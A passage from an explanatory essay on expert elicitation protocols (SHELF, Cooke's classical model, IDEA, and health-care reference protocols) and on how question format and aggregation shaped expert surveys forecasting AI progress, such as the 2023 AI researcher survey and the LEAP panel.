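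*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) develops a correction from a model of this kind and reports preliminary evidence that it reduces partition dependence. A real expert's answers will be much less tidy than the formula's, so the analyst should ask about several ranges before estimating a weight. Showing the expert the contradiction is also better than correcting it silently. An expert who sees both 15% and 28% for the same range may have a good reason to prefer one. If not, the analyst has learned that the expert's belief about that range is only precise to within about 13 percentage points.

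## Running a group: SHELF, Cooke's method and IDEA

Analysts usually question several experts about the same quantity and then need a single distribution. With SHELF, the experts meet and agree on one. With Cooke's method, the analyst questions them separately and combines their answers with a formula. IDEA includes a discussion, but the analyst still combines the answers with a formula. These protocols also set who should take part, how the experts train and when they see each other's answers, so the choice of protocol could affect the result more than the choice between quantiles and chips.

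### A SHELF workshop from start to finish

In July 2014 Tony O'Hagan, who developed SHELF with Jeremy Oakley, led a one-day workshop for a UK Department of Health project and later described it in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. The department wanted to know how many long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. The five experts included an epidemiologist, a statistician and a director of public health. O'Hagan recommends four to eight experts, because a larger group talks for longer without adding much knowledge. The group should not include anyone who is likely to defer to another member. An eminent expert with immovable opinions can send them in writing instead of attending.

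Before the workshop, the organisers collect the relevant data and studies in an evidence dossier, and the experts add anything missing. The group goes through the dossier at the start, because people otherwise rely on whatever evidence comes to mind, which tends to be recent or their own. The experts then work through a training question so the facilitator can find out who has misunderstood quartiles. In the 2014 workshop, the dossier and the training took up the morning, and work on the over-85s began at 14:15.

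The group also has to agree on exactly what it is forecasting. The department needed to know the future number of conditions, but the experts forecast only the percentage change in conditions per 1,000 people. The analysts had good data on the 2012 rate and the future population, so they could multiply the three figures to get the number.

Each expert then privately writes down limits, a median and either quartiles or tertiles. To test the limits, the facilitator asks the experts to imagine hearing that the true value lies just outside them. Anyone who would believe this, instead of suspecting a mistake, should widen the range. The procedure is entirely numerical up to this point. Experts can place chips at this stage instead, but SHELF's guidance recommends quartiles or tertiles over chips because experts placing chips tend to spread them evenly across the bins and may be tempted to build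 a nice shape.

SHELF doesn't use fixed-value questions for the private judgements, because the values would act as anchors. O'Hagan showed this effect with about 180 people at ten training courses. They estimated the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. People who answered the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both. This happened on every course, apart from a single reversal on one of them.

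The software fits a curve to each expert's answers. The facilitator shows all the curves on one chart and asks the experts to explain the differences, referring to the dossier where possible. The facilitator needs to encourage quiet members and limit talkative ones, and has to remember when summing up that an argument isn't twice as strong because two people made it. The written record gives the arguments but not who made them.

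According to SHELF's website, an untrained facilitator who follows the documents carefully should be able to run a competent elicitation. That is plausible for the quartile questions, which come with slides and instructions, but less so for the discussion, which a senior professor can dominate whatever the documents say. O'Hagan describes an experienced facilitator as a requirement.

### What would an impartial observer believe?

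Experts still disagree after the discussion, and pressing them to claim agreement would produce a distribution that none of them holds. SHELF's facilitator instead asks what a rational impartial observer, known as RIO, might reasonably believe after seeing their private judgements and hearing their arguments. RIO would give more weight to the better arguments without siding completely with any one expert. In O'Hagan's experience, experts have always agreed on RIO's distribution. This is reassuring for anyone planning a workshop, but it is weak evidence that the distributions are good, since experts can also agree because they have compromised or want the session to end.

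SHELF makes splitting the difference harder by changing the type of question. If the facilitator asked for RIO's median, the experts would probably negotiate a figure between their own medians, so the facilitator usually asks fixed-value questions instead. By this stage the group has heard so many numbers that a few more are unlikely to act as anchors. The facilitator picks a low value that RIO might give the quantity a 20–30% chance of falling below, a high value that it has a similar chance of exceeding, and a third value in between. The probability for the middle value should be near 40% or 60%, because 50% is too easy an answer.

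In the health workshop, the group agreed that RIO would see a 20% chance of the rate rising by more than 4%. Only one expert had privately put that chance below 25%. The facilitator questioned the figure and the experts had reasons for keeping it, but nobody wrote them down. O'Hagan concedes that a reader will rightly wonder about the figure. A group distribution narrower than the private ones would suggest is the main warning sign of groupthink, unless the discussion explains it.

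Finally, the software fits a curve to the group's three probabilities, and the experts look at its graph and at figures calculated from it. In 2014 they rejected a Student-t curve because it was symmetric, and accepted a lognormal that started at −2%, under which the rate could not fall by more than 2%. The experts were content to ignore that possibility, although it seems a lot to rule out 21 years ahead. By the end of the day the group had produced a distribution for each of three age groups.

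### Cooke's method: scoring the experts

Roger Cooke's "classical model" replaces the discussion with a test. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the quantities of interest and for a set of seed questions. The analyst scores the experts on the seed questions and gives those with better scores more weight in the final average. The method is numerical, although the analyst may draw the results.

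Good seed questions are hard to find. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer questions from the experts' own field whose answers will arrive soon after the elicitation. In their example, experts in November 2019 estimate the shares of unvaccinated children that a World Health Organization report will publish that December. Most studies have to use existing data that the experts are unlikely to have seen. The questions should test how well experts judge their own uncertainty, not how much they remember.

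An expert's three quantiles divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If $M$ is the number of seed questions, $s_k$ the share of truths that fell in range $k$ and $p_k$ the share that should have, the test statistic is

$$2M \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

The sum is the relative information, which is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they diverge. For a calibrated expert and independent questions, the statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

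With ten seed questions, a calibrated expert would average 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 true values in the four ranges. Suppose an overprecise expert gets 3, 2, 2 and 3. The two outer ranges each contribute 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05), or 0.54, and the two inner ones each contribute 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), or −0.16. The relative information is 0.75, the statistic is 20 times that, or 15.0, and the p-value is about 0.002.

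| Truths in the four ranges | Hit rate of the 90% intervals | Test statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 80% | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 100% | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 60% | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 40% | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The top row is the best possible result, since the number of true values in each range must be a whole number. In the third row, an expert whose 90% intervals missed four times out of ten still passes at the usual 5% threshold, so ten questions expose only severe overprecision. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 questions, and point out that the chi-squared curve is a poor approximation with ten.

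They also give an example of how arbitrary the score can be. Two experts give identical answers to ten questions, except that four of the first expert's medians are exactly right. The formula counts an exact hit as falling in the range below the median, which changes that expert's counts from 1, 4, 4, 1 to 1, 6, 2, 1 and lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts shouldn't read much into differences of this size. But the weights are proportional to the score, so the expert with four perfect medians would get about half as much weight as the other.

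The weight also depends on an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat one over the range of everybody's answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23, and quantiles of 45, 50 and 55 score 1.76. The analyst multiplies this score by the calibration score. If the cautious expert has a calibration score of 0.83 and the precise one has 0.002, the products are 0.19 and 0.003, and the precise expert gets less than 2% of the weight. Narrow intervals therefore can't make up for very poor calibration. In the standard version, the analyst also drops everyone below a cut-off, chosen to maximise the combined distribution's score on the seed questions.

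O'Hagan objects to relying on 5% and 95% quantiles at all. When participants on one training course said how long they would allow for a drive to Heathrow airport, their average answer was about 90 minutes whether the question asked for a time they were 95% confident of beating or one they were "almost sure" of beating. The wording had also made little difference in Alpert and Raiffa's experiment. Cooke's method tries to find the experts who have this problem least, but doesn't correct it.

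### Do the weights improve forecasts?

If analysts choose weights to fit the seed questions, good results on those same questions prove little. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, therefore set the weights using about 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. The 49 studies included 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the studies.

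That record depends on their measure of success, the product of calibration and information, which the weights also aim to maximise. On calibration alone, equal weights did better out of sample, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights won on the combined score because their distributions were narrower. A study with ten seed questions also leaves only two for each test, which is too few to measure calibration well. As O'Hagan notes about earlier tests of this kind, they use other seed questions, whereas the analyst cares about quantities nobody knows yet.

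In a second test, Cooke and colleagues checked whether experts really differ in skill. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each made-up expert had answers from many real ones. If differences between experts were just noise, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies, so this is good evidence that some people are consistently better at the task. But a dozen questions may still be too few to show who is best, so the result isn't evidence against equal weights, although Cooke and colleagues treat it as such. In one of their own cases, a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received weight under at least one way of splitting the questions. For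 seven of those eight, the share ranged from none of the weight to all of it, depending on the split.

More seed questions should make the weights steadier. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) offers some evidence from a panel of language models. Cooke weights gave 85.9% accuracy on a multiple-choice test with five seed questions per subject and 87.4% with fifty, though few human experts would be willing to answer that many.

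Adding seed questions helps less when they are related. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes a study of political violence in which eight of the 21 seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. If terrorism had unexpectedly surged worldwide, all eight true values could have fallen in an expert's top range, and a well-calibrated expert would have looked poorly calibrated because of one event. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. In the most extreme simulations, the standard test rejected 68% of perfectly calibrated experts instead of the intended 5%. Seed questions about AI benchmarks would have the same weakness, since faster progress than expected would raise many scores at once.

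Most experts would still fail the test after allowing for this. Across 45 published studies, 75% of experts fail at the 5% threshold, and 53% would fail if the seed questions carried only half the information they appear to.

Calleo also simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions and scored the combined forecasts on new questions with a proper scoring rule. With the usual cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the average penalty was between 6% lower and 1% higher than with equal weights. Without the cut-off, more experts kept some weight and the penalty was 16–19% lower. Simulated experts are only as realistic as the assumptions behind them, and real panels contain more badly calibrated people than these did. Still, an analyst who uses Cooke's scores has a good reason to try the weights without the cut-off. (Correcting the scores for related questions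 made the combined forecasts no better, and often slightly worse, because the standard score's excessive harshness happened to penalise the right people.)

### IDEA and the health protocols

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Its standard question has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the two limits. The experts answer privately, discuss the anonymous results with a facilitator, and answer privately again. The analyst then averages the second answers, with equal weights or with weights from seed questions.

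Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the analyst has to convert the intervals to a common level, usually by stretching them in proportion. Suppose the expert forecasting the wait until AI time horizons reach one working month gives a range of 6 to 18 months, a best guess of 12 and a confidence of 60%. To reach 90%, the analyst multiplies each distance from the best guess by 1.5, which gives 3 to 21 months. But this expert's distribution has a long right tail, with about an 18% chance of a wait longer than 21 months, so the expert would give the stretched interval a probability of about 81%. For a skewed quantity, it's safer to show the expert the new limits and ask whether they fit the 90% level.

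When combining experts' intervals, the analyst should average the probabilities rather than the end points. Cooke and colleagues imagine one expert whose 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another whose interval runs from 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives an interval from 5 to 6, which is just as narrow and which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities puts half of the probability near each expert's answer and preserves the disagreement.

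Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) compare five protocols in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, written for ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. One is the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) version of the Delphi method, in which experts never meet but see anonymous summaries of each other's answers between rounds. Another is a reference protocol for UK health decisions, funded by the Medical Research Council.

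| Protocol | Contact between experts | Source of the final distribution |
|---|---|---|
| SHELF | Open discussion after private judgements | The group agrees on RIO's beliefs |
| Cooke's method | None needed | Average weighted by seed scores |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private rounds | Average, with equal or seed-based weights |
| EFSA's Delphi | Anonymous summaries between rounds | Average |
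| UK health protocol | None during the judgements | Average with equal weights |

Bojke, Soares and colleagues, who also ran the York student experiments, set out the UK protocol in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2022). They reviewed 16 existing guidelines, which fully agreed on only a few points, such as piloting the questions and recording the experts' reasons. Almost no recommendation had experimental support. Their protocol asks for at least five experts, who give their judgements separately, preferably face to face, using either chips or quantiles. The team chose separate judgements partly because clinicians are short of time and partly because seeking agreement can hide real differences between experts. For example, two doctors may disagree about a treatment because they see different patients, and a decision-maker would want to know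 that.

Soares and colleagues recommend protocols according to circumstances rather than ranking them by accuracy. They suggest SHELF, or the UK protocol with a group discussion, when evidence is scarce and experts can learn from one another. They advise against seeking consensus when deciding what further research to fund, because it can hide how much is unknown. Both situations often apply to forecasts of a distant technology, so an organiser could run a SHELF workshop but publish the experts' private distributions beside the agreed one.

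A fair test of whether SHELF or Cooke's method is more accurate would be very demanding. O'Hagan explains that researchers would have to randomly assign a large number of real experts to the protocols, repeat this for many quantities in the experts' fields, and wait for the true values to become known. Comparing the protocols on one panel wouldn't be enough, because the result might depend on a persuasive expert or a lucky set of seed questions.

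### Interviews and online surveys

Interviews are expensive, and researchers have tested whether an online form can replace them. In *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?*, Cruickshank (2018) had students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst give distributions for quantities such as attendance at a basketball game and the day's high temperature, either to an interviewer or through an interactive website. Cruickshank expected interviews to produce wider, more accurate distributions and less careless answering, but found no significant difference where the two versions were directly comparable.

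Participants using the website adjusted a box-and-whisker graphic, while the interviewer used pie charts to represent probabilities, so the two methods differed in their graphics as well as in whether an interviewer was present. Students answering questions about campus life also gain less from an interviewer than a specialist does when turning a complicated argument into three numbers. The study gives some support to carefully designed websites, but none to emailed questionnaires, which Cooke and colleagues advise against for measuring uncertainty.

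When EFSA first tried its own Delphi method, the organisers emailed detailed instructions to the experts, but the answers showed that some people had not read or not understood them. This led to an online training course, which experts can take before a survey or a workshop. A video call avoids most of these problems at little cost. It also suits seed questions about past events, because Hanea and Nane want the facilitator present while experts answer those.

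### Does the protocol matter more than the input format?

The way the analyst combines the experts' answers probably affects accuracy. In their 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of getting a single best guess from a panel. The crudest was to average the experts' medians. Its errors were typically 46% larger than those from averaging the full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result, and 65% larger than those from using performance weights instead of equal ones. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging whole distributions, which needs no seed questions. Performance weights added a further gain of about 13%, which may be overstated because the weights came from the same questions used to measure the errors.

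For example, they asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, and the correct answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533 because a few very high guesses pulled it up, but the medians of the combined distributions were close to 200. By comparison, switching from sliders to markers in Hu and Simmons's experiments typically reduced errors by less than a tenth. Those errors were in whole distributions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that analysts should put more effort into choosing how to combine judgments than into choosing between sliders and markers.

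There is much less evidence that discussion helps. When the York students saw a summary of other people's answers, those who revised their own were no more or less accurate than those who didn't, and Bojke and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the benefit of repeated Delphi rounds. But the summaries were invented and contained no arguments. In a SHELF workshop, an expert may learn from a colleague about a trial they had missed, which is a better reason to revise a judgement than a summary of other people's answers.

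Training has a mixed record too. In *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues list training and warnings about bias among the remedies with conflicting evidence, along with the choice between fixed values and fixed probabilities. Feedback and prompts to consider more information have more consistent support. The nuclear-risk specialists in Hora and colleagues' study gave poor end points despite their training. A practice question is still worth the time because it lets the facilitator catch anyone who has misunderstood the task before their answers reach the results.

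## What question format did to forecasts of AI progress

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of fixed-value and fixed-probability questions about AI. The survey, held in October 2023, drew answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Its main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that machines without human help could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A random half of the respondents gave the chance that this would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

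The combined forecast of the first group, which was given fixed years, reached 50% after 34 years, and the second group's reached it after 17. About 1,700 people answered the question, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and fixed years also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. For comparison, a little over a year of AI news moved the 50% date for both groups together from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in this one.

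Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The table gives the median answer to each question, including those in a similar set about when machines could do every occupation.

| Milestone | Format | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years | 50% in 20 years | 90% in 50 years |
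| All tasks | Fixed years | 10% in 10 years | 30% in 20 years | 50% in 40 years |
| All occupations | Fixed probabilities | 10% in 40 years | 50% in 70 years | 90% in 100 years |
| All occupations | Fixed years | 0% in 10 years | 2% in 20 years | 10% in 50 years |

For tasks, the 50% date is four times as far away as the 10% date in both formats. Both dates are about twice as far away in the fixed-years answers as in the other group's, so the format seems to have moved the forecast without changing its relative spread, at least in the earlier half of the distribution. The fixed-years questions stopped at 40 years, so they provide little information about the later half. The shift was smaller for occupations, where the 10% date was 40 years away in one format and 50 in the other.

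### Why the formats might disagree

Laboratory comparisons of the two kinds of question found only slight differences, but they asked about quantities people know something about, such as local temperatures. Most AI researchers probably had no settled probability that machines would be doing every task by 2043. Someone with a vague belief has to come up with an answer on the spot, and the numbers in the question are the easiest thing to base it on.

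The years named in the question may have anchored the answers. A respondent who sees "10, 20 and 40 years" may assume that the organisers have decades in mind. A survey could test this by giving some respondents 5, 10 and 20 years instead.

The pull towards 50% that affects yes-or-no questions explains only part of the gap. Interpolating between the fixed-probability answers on a logarithmic scale gives a chance of about 26% within 10 years and 83% within 40. The fixed-years group gave 10% and 50%. A pull towards 50% could have lowered the 40-year figure, but it would have raised the 10-year figure.

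The error could also come from the fixed-probability format. Someone who has just written "5 years" for a 10% chance may adjust too little for 50% and 90%, which would make the later dates too early. That can't be the whole explanation either, because the 10% date was already earlier in this format. A sceptic who doubts that the chance will ever reach 90% also has no natural answer to "In how many years will the chance be 90%?", but can write a low percentage for each fixed year. Some people seem to have responded with enormous numbers, since the mean answer to the 90% question was about 457,000 years.

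Each respondent answered in one format throughout the survey, to reduce confusion, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. This was sensible for a survey of busy people, but it means nobody can check whether individual researchers would have contradicted themselves across formats.

### Which format was better calibrated?

The survey can't be used to tell which question format gives more accurate forecasts, because machines can't yet do every task. Even when they can, there will be only one outcome to score. If it comes early, the fixed-probability format will look better, but so would any format that produced early dates. The same format might do badly on a technology that arrives late.

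The narrower milestones are more useful here. The 2023 survey asked about 39 of them, including wiring a house, and each received around 250 estimates. Levermore (2023) scored the narrow tasks in the 2016 survey, using the median expert's forecasts. By Levermore's count, the experts expected AI to have met nine milestones by early 2023, and it had met ten. Their Brier score was 0.21, only modestly better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to everything. Making every forecast later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and making every forecast sooner by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29.

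A shift of 1.5 in either direction was enough to make the forecasts worse than useless, and the two formats in 2023 differed by a factor of two on the main question. If they differ by a similar amount on the narrow tasks, scoring the formats separately should eventually show which was more accurate. However, the test would cover only AI tasks, most of which depend on the same underlying progress.

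### All tasks or all occupations

The wording of the milestone had a larger effect than the choice between years and probabilities. With both formats combined, the forecast probability reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations. The gap has been more than 60 years in all three surveys. Yet an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation, or almost every one.

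Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, and the two sets of questions differed in more than one word. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimated when that would happen. Anyone who had just given a date for the job they thought hardest to automate would naturally put "all occupations" at least that late, while people asked about "every task" may never have thought of a hard case.

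On that reading, the question about occupations made people think harder and could be the better one. But it also gave them a late date to anchor on just before the main question. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to ask some respondents about the hardest *task* first.

The choice of wording matters to anyone who reads about the survey second-hand. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited it and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the date for occupations, which is 69 years later.

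### From three answers to one curve

Respondents typed three numbers without seeing a curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers by least squares, then averaged the fitted probabilities across respondents for each year. A gamma distribution has two parameters, so it usually can't match all three answers exactly.

Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the individual fits were extremely poor. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Least squares treats that as a small error because the gap is under 10 percentage points, but the odds rise from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. Most fits were acceptable, though, and the combined curve hardly moved when Adamczewski refitted everyone's answers with curves that pass through all three points. The quality of the fit therefore matters much more to an analyst quoting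 an individual expert than to one averaging a thousand.

How the experts' forecasts were combined made much more difference. Suppose five experts give a 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 100% chance of a milestone by some date. The mean is 33% and the median is 5%. The fitted probabilities for the automation of all occupations by 2080 and by 2100 were similarly divided, with one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%.

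| Combined forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's rerun gives 2110 for occupations where Grace and colleagues report 2116.) The last row includes the people who thought automation was centuries away, but its spread is narrower than that of either other row. Taking the median removes much of the disagreement from the curve, so someone who reads the curve's spread as the experts' total uncertainty will underestimate that uncertainty.

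Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it partly for convenience. The mean seems better for a decision-maker who does not know which experts are right, because it reflects their disagreement. The median is a reasonable summary of the middle expert's view, provided the range appears beside it. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Averaging the years directly does not work. The median answer for a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310.

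### A panel that answers every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer project that has regularly surveyed the same people since June 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited superforecasters, members of the public and 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists.

Panelists forecast a quantity by giving their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, and put the 25% quantile at 9%. To forecast AI's overall effect on society by 2040, panelists divide 100% among the levels of a scale that has credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. They give a probability for a single event. On some questions, they predict what the panel itself will say at a later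 date, so the organisers can score forecasts on matters with no official statistic.

The question about work hours shows how a baseline can anchor forecasts. The question gave panelists a current figure of 2%, but a later version of the source gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast is nine times the first figure and about four times the second. Anyone who answered by picking a growth factor would therefore have given a forecast roughly twice as high with the better baseline.

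Murphy and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and how much from disagreement. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of expert $i$'s distribution and $m_i$ is its mean, the variance of the pooled distribution is

$$\text{average of } \sigma_i^2 \;+\; \text{variance of } m_i \text{ across experts}$$

The first part came to 49% of the total and the second to 51%. A typical expert's distribution therefore had a standard deviation about 0.7 (the square root of 0.49) times that of the pool. Such a narrow distribution is a sign of overprecision, unless the expert has a good reason to trust their own view over their colleagues'. Experts who took the disagreement seriously would give distributions nearly as wide as the pool.

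### What share of panelists will say "rapid"?

The survey behind a report by Murphy and colleagues described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress, and asked what *percentage of panelists* would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match. In the first version of the report, Murphy and colleagues wrote instead that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most resemble the rapid scenario.

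The blogger titotal explains the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and credits another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, with noticing it. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid anyway. The correct answer to the survey question is 25%, although the expert gives rapid progress no chance. Suppose another expert sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and thinks 80% of panelists will say "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%. That expert should answer 24% if the organisers score the squared error. If they score the absolute error, the best answer is 10%, the more likely of the two shares.

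One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, since the scenario descriptions ran to several pages. Some respondents therefore probably gave the probability of each scenario, while others gave the share of panelists they expected to choose it. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the working paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The new wording matches the question, but there is no way to tell from it which question each respondent thought they were answering.

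Ezra Karger, who helps to run the panel, defended asking about the panel's future opinion. Nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" unless someone decides whether it happened, and a stubborn expert may still be a good judge of what colleagues will conclude. Those are reasonable arguments for including such a question, but titotal's suggestion is better: ask for the expert's own probability as well. (It was one question of 18, and titotal doesn't claim that it undermines the rest.)

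Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The correction doesn't address this. Anyone who expected less progress still had to choose "slow", much as people who expected inflation had only one bin for it when researchers moved the scale down. Presenting this as the slowest possibility may also have made faster progress seem normal.

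### Asking the same people again

Between April and May 2026, the panel answered the question about AI's impact on society again. The wording and the levels stayed the same, so format can't explain any change in the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares panelists who answered both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average barely changed.

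Individual forecasts moved more than these averages suggest, in both directions. Fifteen per cent of participants raised their forecast by more than a whole level, and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Some must have had reasons, but nine months of AI news is unlikely to have made one panelist in nine think AI much less important. Part of this movement is probably noise, which would also affect a survey that asked different people each time but would be harder to notice there.

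The same wave asked about artificial general intelligence, and its wording avoided the earlier confusion. Panelists gave the *probability* that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. They then gave quantiles for the year, assuming it happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance, with quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065. The institute's summary gives 2050 as the median forecast, but that date leaves out the 20% chance that it never happens this century. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median is in the late 2050s. Dynomight's table of sketched forecasts had the same problem. (The multiplication is rough, since the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers.)

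Expert forecasts of METR's time horizons show that answers can conflict when one question asks for a level and another for a date. On 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months, in line with METR's older trend rather than the faster recent one. The median expert also expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. But growing from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so at the same pace it would get there in about nine months, in the autumn of 2027.

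Many of the experts probably answered the first question by extending a trend and the second by choosing a date that sounded right, though they may instead have expected progress to slow sharply in 2027. The superforecasters' answers, 3.5 hours and 2028, were more consistent with each other. A facilitator who had both answers from one expert could point out the conflict and ask which they believed.

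The year-end forecast nearly came true before the survey closed. On 8 May METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four AI results that have since occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

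| Result | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (questions on many school and university subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four results came from the same few years of progress in language models, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent surprises. But all four surprises were in the same direction, and the superforecasters were further off on each. Across the 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend.

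Forecasters did better over a single year. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 people recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
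| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

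These people expected unusually fast AI progress. Half of them thought machines would be able to do every task by 2030, so their success doesn't show that a one-year horizon would have prevented the errors of the tournament's superforecasters. Within the group, though, those who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later.

An outdated anchor may partly explain the largest miss, which was on revenue. The starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure on the form. The same growth from the true total would have given about $22 billion, which closes less than half of the gap to the actual $30.4 billion, so the forecasters mainly underestimated growth. On SWE-bench Verified, some people saw an old starting score of 55% instead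 of 71.7%, but the group still guessed too high.

### A wrong centre or too little spread

Suppose a forecaster's distribution is a bell curve that gave a 10% chance to a score at least as high as the one AI achieved. The actual score is then 1.3 standard deviations above the median. Doubling the spread would have raised that chance to 26%, and centring the curve on the actual score would have raised it to 50%. You can't determine from one result which correction the forecaster needs.

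When there are many results to check, results that keep landing above the median suggest that the centre is too low, while results far out on both sides suggest that the spread is too narrow. By this test, the tournament's AI forecasts were centred on too little progress. Dynomight's sketches also leaned towards slow progress, so the error isn't limited to typed numbers.

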